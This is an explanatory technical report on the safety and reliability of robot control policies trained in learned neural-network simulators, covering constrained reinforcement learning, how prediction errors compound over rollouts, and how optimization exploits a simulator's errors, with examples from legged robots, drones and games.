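# Safety and reliability of policies trained in neural-network simulators

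## What is a learned simulator, and why train a policy in one?

A learned simulator is a neural network that predicts how a machine will respond to commands. Engineers train the network on recordings of the machine in operation, then run it in place of the machine. For a walking robot, the network predicts the robot's motion a fiftieth of a second ahead from its current motion and the command going to its motors. Each prediction becomes part of the next input, until the network has simulated a few seconds of walking. A second network, the policy, learns to control the robot from these simulated runs before it is used on the real robot.

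The method is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, as measured by a numerical score. Here the trials take place in a simulator that predicts what would happen, and some of its predictions are wrong, so a policy that keeps the simulated robot upright may let the real one fall.

Many researchers call the predicting network a "world model", a term that also covers systems that generate video. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) found no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. Narrower terms are more useful for discussing safety. A *dynamics model* predicts a system's next state from its current (and recent) states and the action taken. A *learned simulator* is a dynamics model run step by step in place of the real system, and each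 run is called a *rollout*.

### The problem a policy has to solve

The *state* is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, such as a robot's speed, tilt and joint angles. The *action* is the command, such as a target angle for each joint. A *policy*, written π, is the rule that picks an action from what the robot observes. Each step yields a *reward* r, a number that measures how well the task is going, and a *safety cost* c, which might be 1 whenever the robot's body strikes something and 0 otherwise.

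Both add up over time, with later steps counting for less. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, write the two totals as

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t\Big],\qquad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma_c^{\,t}\, c_t\Big].$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over many runs of the policy. The *discount factors* γ and γ_c lie between 0 and 1 and shrink the weight of each further step. J is the reward return and J_C the *cost return*. The designer also fixes a *cost limit* ℓ and looks for the policy that solves

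$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le \ell .$$

A policy counts as safe if its cost return stays within the limit.

This is a weaker notion of safety than the everyday one, for two reasons. First, discounting gives later collisions less weight. The *effective horizon*, 1/(1−γ), is roughly the number of future steps that matter. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, it is 100 steps, or two seconds for a robot that receives fifty commands a second, and a collision six seconds ahead carries about a twentieth of the weight of one happening now. Second, the limit applies to an average over runs. With a cost of 1 per step in collision and the same discount factor, the worst possible cost return is 100, so a limit of 1 allows a policy that avoids collisions in ninety-nine runs and leaves the robot jammed against a wall for the whole of the hundredth. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement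 Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) points out that many safety tasks instead limit the undiscounted total over an episode. The same number sets a different constraint on that total than on a discounted sum.

Tangri and Calliess describe the simulator as a copy of the real problem, with the same states, actions, rewards and costs. It differs only in how one state leads to the next and which states a run starts from. Training in the simulator therefore limits the *simulated* cost return. The robot's owner cares about the real cost return, which does not appear in the training calculation.

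### Why not train on the machine itself?

A learner that uses trial and error on the real machine has to visit harmful states to learn to avoid them. Tangri and Calliess give this as their first reason for training in simulation, and their second is the time that training on the real machine takes.

Training a legged robot on hardware can take a long time and risk damaging the robot. In *Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) report that PPO, the standard training algorithm for walking robots, used 250 million transitions (single steps from one state to the next) to learn to follow velocity commands in a physics simulator. At fifty transitions a second, a real robot would have to walk nonstop for 58 days to collect that many. They also trained a policy and a dynamics model together in simulation, using new data from the policy's own attempts, and counted more than 20 failures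 on average. On hardware, each failure would have risked damaging the robot, and a person or a separate recovery policy would have had to put it back on its feet.

Engineers have long used physics simulators to avoid training on real machines. They write down equations for rigid bodies, motors and contacts, and fill in masses and friction coefficients. The simulation never quite matches the real machine. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) write that training a robot arm on the real robot is costly and unsafe, while training it in a simulator runs into the gap between simulation and reality. But the assumptions of a physics simulator are at least stated. An engineer who doubts the friction coefficient can measure it, or train the policy across a range of values so that no single value matters much.

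A learned simulator spreads whatever it has learned about friction across its network's weights, so there is no friction coefficient to look up. Its assumptions are, in effect, whatever its training recordings happened to contain. But it can capture effects that nobody wrote an equation for, and it can be built where no good physics simulator exists.

A learned simulator is less clearly helpful where a good physics simulator already exists. In a comparison by Li and colleagues, fitting the network took 50 minutes and training the policy in it took another 5, while training with PPO in the physics simulator took 10. The two policies followed commands about equally well on the real robot. The six million transitions used to fit the network also came from a physics simulator, so the network was largely a copy of one. Li and colleagues say the approach is strongest where accurate or efficient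 simulation is infeasible.

### How recordings become a simulator

The raw material is a log of transitions: the state at time *t*, the action taken, and the state that followed. In the simplest version, a network *f* with adjustable weights φ takes the first two and predicts the third, and training adjusts the weights to make

$$\sum_t \big\lVert f_\phi(s_t,a_t)-s_{t+1}\big\rVert^2$$

as small as possible. The difference that remains on a single step from a true state is the *one-step error*. Many models put out a mean and a spread for the next state instead of a single guess. Either way, the fit constrains the network only near the recorded states and actions. Elsewhere it still returns a prediction, and the prediction may be nonsense.

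A simulation starts from a chosen state. The policy outputs an action, the network predicts the next state from the current state and that action, and the process repeats from the predicted state. Small errors compound over the run.

### Three uses of the same network

Engineers can do three different things with a finished dynamics model, and an error in it does different damage in each.

*Planning during operation.* The robot's computer samples many candidate action sequences, runs each through the model, and carries out the start of the most promising one. Planners commonly repeat this every few moments from a newly measured state. Janner (2020) notes in *Model-based reinforcement learning* that this replanning can compensate for small errors in the model. However, the model has to run on the robot, fast enough to keep up with the replanning.

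A learned simulator can be used only for evaluation, to estimate how well a finished policy from elsewhere would perform. The survey *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026) lists one such system, WorldGym, whose subtitle describes it as an environment for policy evaluation. An inaccurate model makes the estimate inaccurate, but it has not influenced the policy being tested.

When a learned simulator is used to train a policy, the model generates artificial experience, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy on it. This report is about that use. The model is used only before deployment, so no new measurements correct it while the robot is running. By then, its errors have already shaped the policy's weights through millions of updates that rewarded whatever scored well in the model.

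The psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested in 1943 that organisms carry internal models of the world and try out actions on them. In 1990 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed using recurrent neural networks as such models for artificial agents. Richard Sutton's Dyna, published in 1990 and 1991, set out the loop still used today: gather real experience, fit a model, generate more experience from the model, improve the policy, and repeat. PILCO (2011) applied this method to control problems using Gaussian processes, a statistical technique that needs little data but copes badly with many dimensions. Neural networks have since replaced them. In 2018 David Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a network's simulation of a video game based on Doom, then moved it to the real game. Janner and colleagues' MBPO (2019) kept its rollouts short and started each from a recorded state, and MOPO (2020) adapted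 the approach to fixed datasets. DayDreamer brought learned models to physical robots by 2023. In 2025 Li and colleagues trained policies over hundred-step rollouts in their Robotic World Model (RWM), then ran them on a four-legged robot and a humanoid with no further training on the hardware. They describe RWM as the first framework to do this reliably "without any domain-specific knowledge". Those qualifiers matter because earlier work had already used learned models on physical robots.

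### One system step by step

RWM-U, the uncertainty-aware successor to RWM, is a good worked example because *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) gives nearly every setting. While RWM keeps collecting new data with the current policy during training, RWM-U works offline, meaning that it gets one fixed dataset and doesn't use the robot again until deployment.

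The model represents ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, with 45 numbers at each step: three each for the body's velocity, its rotation and the direction of gravity, and twelve each for the positions, speeds and torques of the joints. The action is twelve target positions, one per joint. Unitree G1, a humanoid, needs 96 numbers and 29 targets. These numbers leave out a good deal, such as how slippery the floor is, so the network also takes recent history as input, since slipperiness will have affected it.

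The network's body is a gated recurrent unit, or GRU, a type of layer that carries a memory vector from one step to the next and learns how much of it each new input should overwrite. RWM-U has two such layers of 256 units. They feed five prediction heads, each a small network with a hidden layer of 128 units that predicts a mean and a spread for each of the 45 numbers. The heads make up an *ensemble*, several models trained on the same task. However, Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, rebuilt the model and found that each member shares 89% of its parameters with every other, so the members are not fully separate models.

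Training then goes as follows.

1. **Collect the data.** The standard setting uses six million transitions. For experiments with real data, ANYmal D walked about under random velocity commands for roughly an hour, which gave 200,000 transitions to mix with simulated ones. The collection software rejected any command that would take the robot outside a marked rectangle.
2. **Fit the model.** Training cuts the logs into windows of 40 steps. The network reads the first 32 (0.64 seconds) and predicts the remaining 8, taking its own predictions as input as it goes. The loss is the average error over those 8 steps. This takes about an hour on a single graphics card.
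3. **Start the simulated robots.** The program sets up 4,096 of them, each from a state in the recordings.
4. **Roll out.** For 100 steps, or two seconds of simulated time, the policy chooses an action for each robot and the heads predict what follows. The average of their five means becomes the next state.
5. **Score.** The program computes a reward from the predicted states and subtracts a penalty where the five heads disagree.
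6. **Update the policy.** PPO adjusts the policy towards actions that scored well, and the program goes back to step 3, up to 2,500 times.

One pass through steps 3 to 6 produces 409,600 transitions, or about 2.3 hours of robot motion. All 2,500 passes would produce about 237 days of motion, from a dataset that covers about 33 hours in the standard setting. The policy therefore learns mostly from the network's output, and the recordings affect it only through the fitted network and the starting states.

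This loop has no cost limit. RWM-U handles danger through the reward: the policy earns up to 1 point per step for following the commanded speed, loses 1 for each undesired contact, and loses more the further the body tilts. A rollout also ends early when the model predicts a failure, which cuts off any further reward. A policy may therefore accept some collisions if they let it earn enough reward for speed, whereas the constrained problem rules out any policy over the limit, however fast. The penalties and early endings both depend on predicted states, so a collision that the network fails to predict goes unpenalized in training.

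### How small is small?

Based on its layer sizes, the part of RWM-U that predicts the robot's state has about one million weights. Models that work from camera images are far bigger. *RoboJEPA* (2026), a study of how robotic world models improve with scale, covers predictors with about 22 million to 8.4 billion weights.

A small network is enough here because the input is a few dozen numbers per step instead of a picture. A single policy update requires 100 predictions in sequence for each of 4,096 robots, and a large video model could hardly do this thousands of times. Training a model on its own predictions also takes a lot of memory. When Li and colleagues tried it with transformers, the architecture behind large language models, they ran into the memory limits of the graphics card. A large model would also need more data, and even an hour of real walking, which takes a lot of work to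 collect, is very little for fitting billions of weights.

It may also be possible to prove properties of small networks. Some mathematical tools can bound a network's output over a whole region of inputs, instead of testing it point by point, but the computation they need grows steeply with the size of the network. They may be able to handle a dynamics model with a few small layers. RWM-U would still be difficult, because it has a million weights and its output is fed back into it a hundred times.

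## Why do small prediction errors grow over a simulated run?

A dynamics model can predict a robot's tilt to within half a degree one step ahead and still be far off later in a simulated run, because each prediction starts from the slightly wrong one before it. Over the hundred consecutive predictions that a policy in training depends on, the error may stay at half a degree or grow until the simulated robot has fallen over. How much it grows depends on the robot and the policy as well as on the network.

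### Where the first error comes from

Too little training data is the most obvious source of one-step error. Singh trained the rebuilt RWM model on eight recorded episodes of walking. Its one-step error was 7.5% of the size of the state on those episodes and 12% on two other episodes, even though the robot, gait and terrain were the same. Limited capacity is another source, because a network with a fixed number of weights smooths over detail it cannot represent.

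Some errors would remain however much data the network was trained on, because its input lacks a variable that affects the outcome. In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) built a small artificial system in which the effect of a command changed from one run to the next, and the network's input contained no information about the change. When they set all commands to zero, so that the hidden variable had no effect, accuracy improved about a hundredfold. For a walking robot, the hidden variable might be the friction of the floor or the weight of a payload.

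Contact with the floor causes a different kind of error. As a foot drops the last millimetre to the floor, it goes from swinging freely to carrying the robot's weight, and the forces on the leg jump. The usual networks are continuous functions, so they fit the jump as a steep slope and are wrong on both sides of it. Li and colleagues had to pretrain RWM before using it for walking, but not for their robot-arm tasks. They attributed the need for pretraining to discontinuous dynamics and to falls that cut runs short.

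Randomness in the machine also causes prediction error, and a better model cannot remove it. *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model* (2026) gives the example of a single number that shrinks by a tenth at each step and then receives a random kick. A model fitted to one-step data estimated the shrinkage factor almost exactly, at 0.9001 against a true 0.9. Its mean squared error sixteen steps ahead was still five times its one-step error, because the effects of sixteen kicks had added up. A rollout that draws a new random kick at each step would reproduce this spread. A rising error curve therefore does not by itself show that a model is bad.

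### The growth bound

Leave randomness aside and suppose that the true system and the model start from the same state and receive the same actions. Write *f* for the true dynamics, *f̂* for the model, and *e*ₖ for the distance between the predicted state ŝₖ and the true state sₖ after *k* steps. The derivation needs two numbers:

- ε is the largest one-step error the model makes anywhere along the rollout.
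- L is the most by which the true system can stretch a difference in one step. If two states are a distance *d* apart and receive the same action, their successors are at most *Ld* apart. Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant.

Song, Wang and Li (2026), in *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization*, give the standard proof. Add and subtract *f*(ŝₖ, aₖ), the state that the real system would have reached from the *predicted* state:

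$$e_{k+1}\;\le\;\underbrace{\lVert \hat f(\hat s_k,a_k)-f(\hat s_k,a_k)\rVert}_{\text{new error, at most }\varepsilon}\;+\;\underbrace{\lVert f(\hat s_k,a_k)-f(s_k,a_k)\rVert}_{\text{old error, stretched to at most }L e_k}.$$

Each step therefore stretches the old error by up to L and adds up to ε on top. Since *e*₀ = 0, repeating this *k* times gives

$$e_k\;\le\;\varepsilon\,(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{k-1}).$$

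For L below 1, the sum never exceeds ε/(1−L), however long the rollout. For L equal to 1 it grows in a straight line, and for L above 1 it grows exponentially. With ε = 0.01:

| Stretch per step, L | Bound after 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1.05 | 0.13 | 2.1 | 26 |

If the state were a tilt angle in radians, the one-step error would be about half a degree. After 100 steps (two seconds), the bound is about 6 degrees in the first row and 57 degrees in the second. In the third it is more than four full turns, which is too large to rule out any tilt. A stretch of 1.05 is realistic, because a weight balanced on top of a 1.6-metre pole topples at about that rate at fifty steps a second.

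In the third row, improving one-step accuracy helps little. Halving ε halves the bound, but the bound doubles about every 14 steps, so it reaches the same value only about 0.3 seconds later in the simulation. Lowering L from 1.05 to 1.02 would reduce the 100-step bound from 26 to about 3.

The bound is a worst case and is often very loose. It assumes every new error pushes in the most damaging direction. If the errors were independent and random in direction, an L of exactly 1 would typically give an error of about 0.1 after 100 steps, rather than the bound's 1. L is also the largest stretch in any single step, and a system can briefly stretch some differences even though all of them eventually shrink to zero.

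The proof also needs ε to be small at the *predicted* states, which may lie away from the recordings, whereas engineers usually measure one-step error at recorded states. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) proves the same formula with the roles of the model and the real system exchanged. In that version, the one-step error only has to be small at true states, but L is the stretch of the learned model instead of the real system. Ordinary one-step training doesn't keep that stretch small, so under either version, low error on held-out transitions doesn't guarantee an accurate long rollout.

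### The machine matters more than the network

Lambert and colleagues tested how well this account applies to trained networks. They built systems with three state variables, in which one parameter, the pole ρ, determines whether differences eventually die out (ρ below 1) or grow without limit (ρ above 1). They trained one-step networks on 100 runs of each system and compared the networks' long-run predictions with the system's actual behavior. In clearly stable systems, the error settled at a steady level and did not compound. Accuracy fell quickly as ρ approached 1, and above 1 the predictions diverged too fast to plot the error usefully. Across their experiments on simulated and real data, the system's dynamics affected the size and shape of the error more than the type of network or the training method did.

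Small prediction errors grow quickly for legged robots and drones, which are unstable without control. A sequence of motor commands that keeps a robot upright from one starting state will tip it over from a slightly different one. Abrupt contacts make the problem worse. At touchdown, two almost identical states can lead to very different next states, so a single step can greatly magnify a small error.

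A policy that reacts to the state changes the picture. With a fixed list of actions, L depends on the machine alone. With a policy π, a difference in state also causes a difference in action, and Song and colleagues write the combined effect over one step as

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial s}+\frac{\partial f}{\partial a}\,\frac{d\pi}{ds}.$$

The first term is how much the machine itself stretches differences between states, and the second is the effect of the policy's reaction. In a system with one state variable that follows s′ = 1.05s + a, differences grow by a factor of 1.05 per step if the policy does nothing. A policy that always applies a = −0.25s changes the system to s′ = 0.8s, and the 100-step bound drops from 26 to 0.05. A policy that reacts too strongly, with a = −2.2s, produces s′ = −1.15s, so the state oscillates with growing amplitude and the bound rises to about 78,000.

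So the same dynamics model can be adequate for one policy and useless for another, and L changes with every policy update during training. Forecast tests usually replay recorded actions, so they don't measure this dependence on the policy. Replaying actions may overstate the error for an unstable robot, since nothing corrects the simulated robot when it starts to tip. It may also understate the error for a half-trained policy that reacts badly.

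### Training on true states or on the model's own predictions

The simplest way to train a dynamics model is *teacher forcing*. At every step, the network receives the true recorded state and predicts the next one, and training reduces the error in that prediction. The steps are independent, so a graphics card can process them in parallel. But in a rollout, the network receives its own slightly wrong predictions as inputs, and its training data never includes such states.

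The alternative is to train on rollouts, as RWM-U does. The loss is then the average error over N steps that the network predicts from its own output. If a small error at step 2 leads to a large one at step 8, the loss rises, so training pushes the network towards responses that damp its own errors. Teacher forcing trains the network to reduce only ε in the bound, while rollout training also trains it to reduce the stretch of the learned model. Rollout training is slower because the N predictions have to run one after another.

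Li and colleagues present this as the central idea of RWM, and they set N to 8. In their comparison across robot arms, four-legged robots and humanoids, the rollout-trained version had the lowest prediction error on every task. In one of their charts, the relative error is 0.47 for N = 8 and 3.99 for teacher forcing, but the chart doesn't specify the data or the length of the forecast.

Singh's reproduction tested the claim on recordings that the models had not trained on. The public dataset holds ten 20-second episodes of ANYmal D walking. Singh split them into five pairs and, for each pair, trained both kinds of model on the other eight episodes, using three random seeds. Each model received 32 true states and then predicted the next 368 steps (7.4 seconds) on its own, using the recorded actions. Averaged over those steps, the teacher-forced models' error was 5.9 times that of the rollout-trained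 models. The rollout-trained models had lower error on all ten episodes. If the two methods were equally good, one or the other would do better on all ten by chance about once in 500 times.

At a single step, the order reversed, and teacher forcing was slightly more accurate on 300 short windows. This is expected, since teacher forcing trains on exactly that target. It was more accurate in only six of the ten episodes.

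Two good models or two useless ones could produce a ratio of 5.9, so Singh also scored some trivial forecasts. The figures below come from one pair of held-out episodes. They are averages over all steps up to the given length, on a scale where 1 is roughly the normal variation of the state.

| Forecast length | Teacher forcing | Rollout training | Assume nothing changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
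| 8 steps | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| 100 steps | 1.04 | 0.49 | 0.95 |
| 368 steps | 3.79 | 0.54 | 1.09 |

Over 368 steps, predicting the average state from the training data gives an error of 0.94. The teacher-forced model's error was about four times as large, while the rollout-trained model's was clearly smaller. The factor of 5.9 between the two models therefore compares one that more or less works with one whose predictions have drifted too far to be useful.

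The 100-step row matters most here because RWM and RWM-U train their policies on rollouts of that length. At that length, even the better model's error is about half the state's normal variation. In Singh's tests, the model that Li and colleagues released does no better on this measure (0.50) but does better on a second one (0.33 against 0.48). Its training data may have included these episodes. Some of the error could be harmless. If the simulated legs fall slightly out of step with the recorded ones, every joint angle is wrong, but the gait is still realistic. Forecast error alone cannot distinguish this case from one in which the simulated robot stays upright when the real one would fall.

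Rollout training helped other kinds of network too. Over 368 steps, Singh's teacher-forced transformer and plain feed-forward network both diverged. Rollout training brought their errors down to 2.0 and 1.4, which is still worse than predicting the average. A fourth design failed under both training methods, possibly because of a fault in the rebuild. The best number of training rollout steps, N, is unsettled. Rollouts of 16 and 32 steps beat 8 at first, but they needed 1.35 and 1.81 times as much computation per training iteration, and the 8-step version overtook them on some measures when it trained for longer.

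The evidence covers only one robot with one gait on flat ground, and the dataset has 10,000 rows, or 200 seconds of walking. Each model trained on about 0.13% as much data as RWM used. Singh trained no policy, so the reproduction does not show how much a better forecast improves one. Its results on unseen episodes do support the direction of Li and colleagues' claim, under decision rules that Singh fixed before most of the runs.

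### When rollout training should help

Rollout training does not always improve forecasts. In the example of the shrinking number with random kicks, training on eight-step rollouts gave 0.893 instead of 0.9001, and its long forecasts were no better. *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains when rollout training helps, at least for linear systems. It compares three options: a one-step model with a one-step loss, a one-step model with a multi-step loss (which is rollout training), and a *direct* model with separate parameters for each future step.

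When the model's input contains the whole state and the model has the right form, the plain one-step model becomes the most accurate as data accumulates. It has the fewest parameters to estimate, and each additional transition improves all of its forecasts. A direct model, which fits each future step separately, needs more parameters for longer forecasts. When the input omits part of the state, even the best one-step model is biased, and applying it repeatedly compounds the bias. A direct model avoids this compounding and can be considerably more accurate.

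Robots fall into the second group. The 45 numbers that describe ANYmal D leave out the floor, and a neural network never has exactly the right form. The theory doesn't apply directly to RWM, because the theory's linear predictors use only the latest observation, while RWM also receives 32 steps of history that may reveal some of the missing information. But it offers an explanation for why one-step training is enough for a toy system and fails badly on a robot.

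### Predicting several steps at once

Predicting a whole block of future states at once might slow the growth of errors, because the model feeds its predictions back less often. In Song and colleagues' system, the policy outputs a short sequence of actions, called a *chunk*, and the model uses the current state and the whole chunk to predict all the resulting states together. On simulated humanoid tasks, the model's error grew much more slowly than that of a one-step model.

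Policies did best with chunks of 2 or 4 steps and got worse at 5, which Song and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of predicting further ahead directly. A 100-step rollout would still need at least 20 chunks, each starting from the previous one's output. In simulation, the policy must also choose a whole chunk of actions without observing the states in between, although on the robot it carries out only the first action and then plans again.

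Their hardware result is weak evidence about forecasting. With their policy, a four-legged Unitree Go2 stayed up on its hind legs for 20 seconds in 7 of 10 trials, against 4 of 10 for a policy trained with SAC, a standard algorithm that uses no dynamics model. Ten trials per policy are too few to show which is better, and the experiment does not compare chunked with one-step prediction. Predicting in chunks may have a clearer benefit in training. Methods that improve a policy by passing gradients back through the rollout multiply the one-step stretch factors together, as the bound does, and chunking leaves fewer factors to multiply. PPO, which RWM uses, does not pass gradients through the model, so it would not get this benefit.

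*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more ambitious version, a diffusion model (a network that generates its output by gradually removing noise) that predicts entire sequences. Policies trained in the one-step models used for comparison got clearly worse as the simulated horizon grew from one step to only five. The paper attributes the diffusion model's advantage both to its flexibility and to predicting the whole sequence together, but the comparison does not separate the two.

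By contrast, when *Envisioning the Future, One Step at a Time* (2026) compared ways of predicting where billiard balls would be half a second later, fifty small steps gave the most accurate positions and a single large jump did significantly worse. A large jump has to account for every collision in one calculation, which a network of limited size cannot do well. Longer steps therefore reduce compounding error but make each prediction harder, and the best step length depends on the system and the size of the network.

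### Predicting in a compressed state

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* lists a different remedy first, which is to predict a compact internal representation, called a *latent* state, instead of the raw measurements. An encoder network turns recent measurements into a short list of numbers, the model predicts the list's next values, and a decoder converts them into physical quantities when someone needs those. The latent state is meant to leave out sensor noise and irrelevant detail, so that the model has less to get wrong and feeds less error into later steps.

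Rao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SkyJEPA*, measured how prediction errors grow when simulating a quadrotor drone. Their latent model is tiny, with about 9,000 weights, and learned from 20,000 simulated ten-second flights in which mass, drag and motor strength varied. To isolate compounding, they divided a model's error when it runs on its own predictions by its error when it receives true past states. After 60 steps (three seconds), the ratio was about 2.4 for an ordinary state-predicting network and 1.4 for the latent model. Over the first ten steps, however, the latent model's ratio was higher.

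The ordinary network's predictions of the drone's position were off by 8.80 metres on average. The latent model with a generic decoder reduced that error to 5.56 metres. Replacing the generic decoder with a physics-based one reduced it to 1.43 metres, and the error in the drone's orientation fell from 40 degrees to under 5. The physics-based decoder computes acceleration from thrust, mass and gravity, lets the network add a correction, and integrates the result into velocity and position.

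Most of the gain therefore came from known equations. A latent model that Rao and colleagues trained in a more conventional way did almost as well, reaching 1.53 metres with the same decoder. They did not try the physics-based calculation with an ordinary state-predicting network, so it is unclear how much the latent state contributes once the physics is included.

In outdoor flights, the full system followed a circular path with an average error of 0.24 metres, compared with 0.39 metres for the ordinary network. Both used the model to plan in flight, replanning constantly and looking only 15 steps ahead, so errors never had long to build up. Rao and colleagues did not train a policy over long rollouts. The crudest remedy for error growth in such training is to keep the rollouts short as well, but this hides whatever goes wrong later.

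## Why does training lead a policy to the model's errors?

The bound on error growth applies to a fixed policy, but training keeps whichever policy has scored best in the model so far. A policy can score well because it controls the robot well or because the model's errors raise its score. The score doesn't distinguish between these, so training selects for both. This happens even if the errors are as likely to lower a policy's score as to raise it.

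### Choosing the best of many noisy scores

Smith and Winkler (2006) describe the simplest form of this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose three options are all worth zero. An analyst estimates the value of each, with errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 1, and picks the option with the highest estimate. That estimate averages 0.85, so the analyst expects to gain 0.85 but gets nothing. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but picking the highest introduces a bias that grows with the number of options, to about 2.0 for 30 options and 3.2 for 1,000.

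With a dynamics model the problem is worse, because the errors are not the same size for every policy. They tend to be small for a policy that keeps the robot near the recorded states and large for one that leaves them. Suppose training had to choose among 1,000 policies of two kinds:

| Kind of policy | Number | Real return | Standard deviation of the model's error | Typical best score in the model |
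|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays near the recordings | 900 | 50 | 1 | 53 |
| Leaves the recordings | 100 | 40 | 10 | 65 |

The policy that scores highest in the model is almost always one that strays from the recordings, even though the model's average error is zero both for such policies and for the 900 that stay close. It scores about 65 in the model but 40 in reality, which is 10 less than any of those 900.

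Real training improves one policy step by step instead of choosing from a list, but the effect is similar. Write the policy's return in the model as

$$\hat J(\pi)=J(\pi)+\Delta(\pi),$$

where J is the real return and Δ is the model's error about that policy. Each update changes the policy's weights in a direction that should raise the sum. Early in training there is usually a lot of room to raise J, so much of the gain is real. At the best real policy, no small change raises J any further, and any slope left in the score comes from Δ alone. Training then moves the policy away from the best one while its score continues to rise.

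Optimization can exploit a model's errors even when the model is highly accurate on its training data (*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, 2025). Scoring the finished policy in a second model trained on separate data is not a reliable check. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) shows that this method can still produce false gains unless the models have the right form and use no regularization (adjustments that favour simpler fits). Two networks of the same design, trained on similar logs, may well make the same mistakes.

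### Policies that scored well only in the model

The Doom agent is the best-known early case. In the game, monsters across a room throw fireballs, and the agent earns a point for every time step it survives, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, trained the agent's simulator on recordings of random play. In some runs the agent found tricks that don't work in the real game. It moved in a way that kept the simulated monsters from ever shooting, and if a fireball began to form, it could move to make the fireball disappear.

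The network draws each next state at random from a predicted distribution, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. Ha and Schmidhuber trained agents at five temperatures:

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

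The agent with a nearly perfect score in the model did no better in the real game than random play, which scores 210. Adding noise to the model made the agent's tricks less reliable, so it had to learn to dodge, but too much noise hurt performance again. Choosing the noise level (temperature) by scores in the model would have led to 0.10, whereas 1.15 gave the best results in the real game. The agent also had access to the network's internal memory, which made the network easier to manipulate. A policy that receives only predicted measurements does not have this access.

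The same thing happened with models that predict physical states. In *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) trained policies for simulated robots, with a physics simulator standing in for reality. When they used a single network as the model for a swimming robot, the policy's predicted performance rose during training while its performance in the physics simulator fell. They argue that the usual protections against overfitting, such as testing on held-out data, are not enough. Those protections assume that future inputs will resemble past ones, but policy training pushes the robot towards states where data is scarce.

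Kurutach and colleagues trained several networks and picked one at random to predict each step, so that a policy could not rely on the errors of any single network. Policies improved as the number of networks rose to 20. Averaging the networks' predictions did not stop policies from exploiting errors. This matters for RWM-U, which averages the predictions of its five heads and relies instead on a penalty for their disagreement. Kurutach and colleagues also found that training the networks on multi-step predictions did not significantly improve the policies. Such training may give better forecasts, as it did in Singh's tests, without removing the incentive to exploit the remaining errors.

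The problem can be hard to notice. In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, Kieto (2026) built a 660,000-weight model of a battle game between two teams of five heroes and trained a policy in it over rollouts of 1,400 steps. The policy reached about 30 wins in 60 real games. Further training in the model cut that to between zero and eight wins within four to six updates, and this happened repeatedly. The reward in the model barely tracked real wins (a correlation of 0.23), and nothing else Kieto measured inside the model did much better. In the real games, the policy was learning to stop fighting because the model gave too much reward for gaining experience safely and penalized deaths.

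The model predicted about the right number of tower falls on the games used to train it, but 1.79 times the real number on new games played by the final policy. Kieto tested how much such errors matter by running the same policy training in two frozen models. Policies trained in the original model won 49% of real games, while those trained in a model that had also learned from the policy's own games won 58%. These results cover one game and one opponent, and only games the policy played from the stronger starting side.

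Training does not always exploit the model's errors. In *Dream-MPC* (2026), predicted and actual returns stayed close on a task of swinging up a two-part pendulum, across three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper suggests that the short prediction horizon and replanning at every step probably helped, but a policy trained over hundred-step rollouts has neither.

### Why lower prediction error may not give a better policy

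Lowering a model's prediction error does not necessarily make it better for training a policy, because the error is an average over recorded transitions and the policy's return may depend on only a few of them. Suppose 1% of a walking robot's recorded transitions are stumbles. One model has a squared error of 0.10 on ordinary steps and 1.0 on stumbles, for an average of 0.109. Another has 0.08 on ordinary steps and 2.0 on stumbles, for an average of 0.099. The second model has the lower average, but its error is twice as large on the transitions that determine whether the robot falls.

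Researchers call it *objective mismatch* when a model is trained to reduce one quantity but its users care about another. *Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an image-prediction model that uses its limited capacity to predict the background instead of a small moving object, because the background covers more pixels.

*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) compared each model's likelihood, the probability it assigns to the recorded outcomes, with the reward earned by a planner that used the model. The comparison covered 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot. Higher likelihood on recordings of expert control tended to go with higher reward, but there was no clear trend when likelihood was measured on data that covered the whole range of states.

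One experiment adjusted only the last layer of a cart-pole model, about 1% of its weights, to make the planner perform worse without lowering the model's likelihood on the data. The reward fell from 176 to 98, and the likelihood rose slightly. So a standard accuracy test can miss a change that cuts the reward by almost half. Because the weights were deliberately adjusted to hurt the planner, the experiment does not show how often ordinary training produces such a model.

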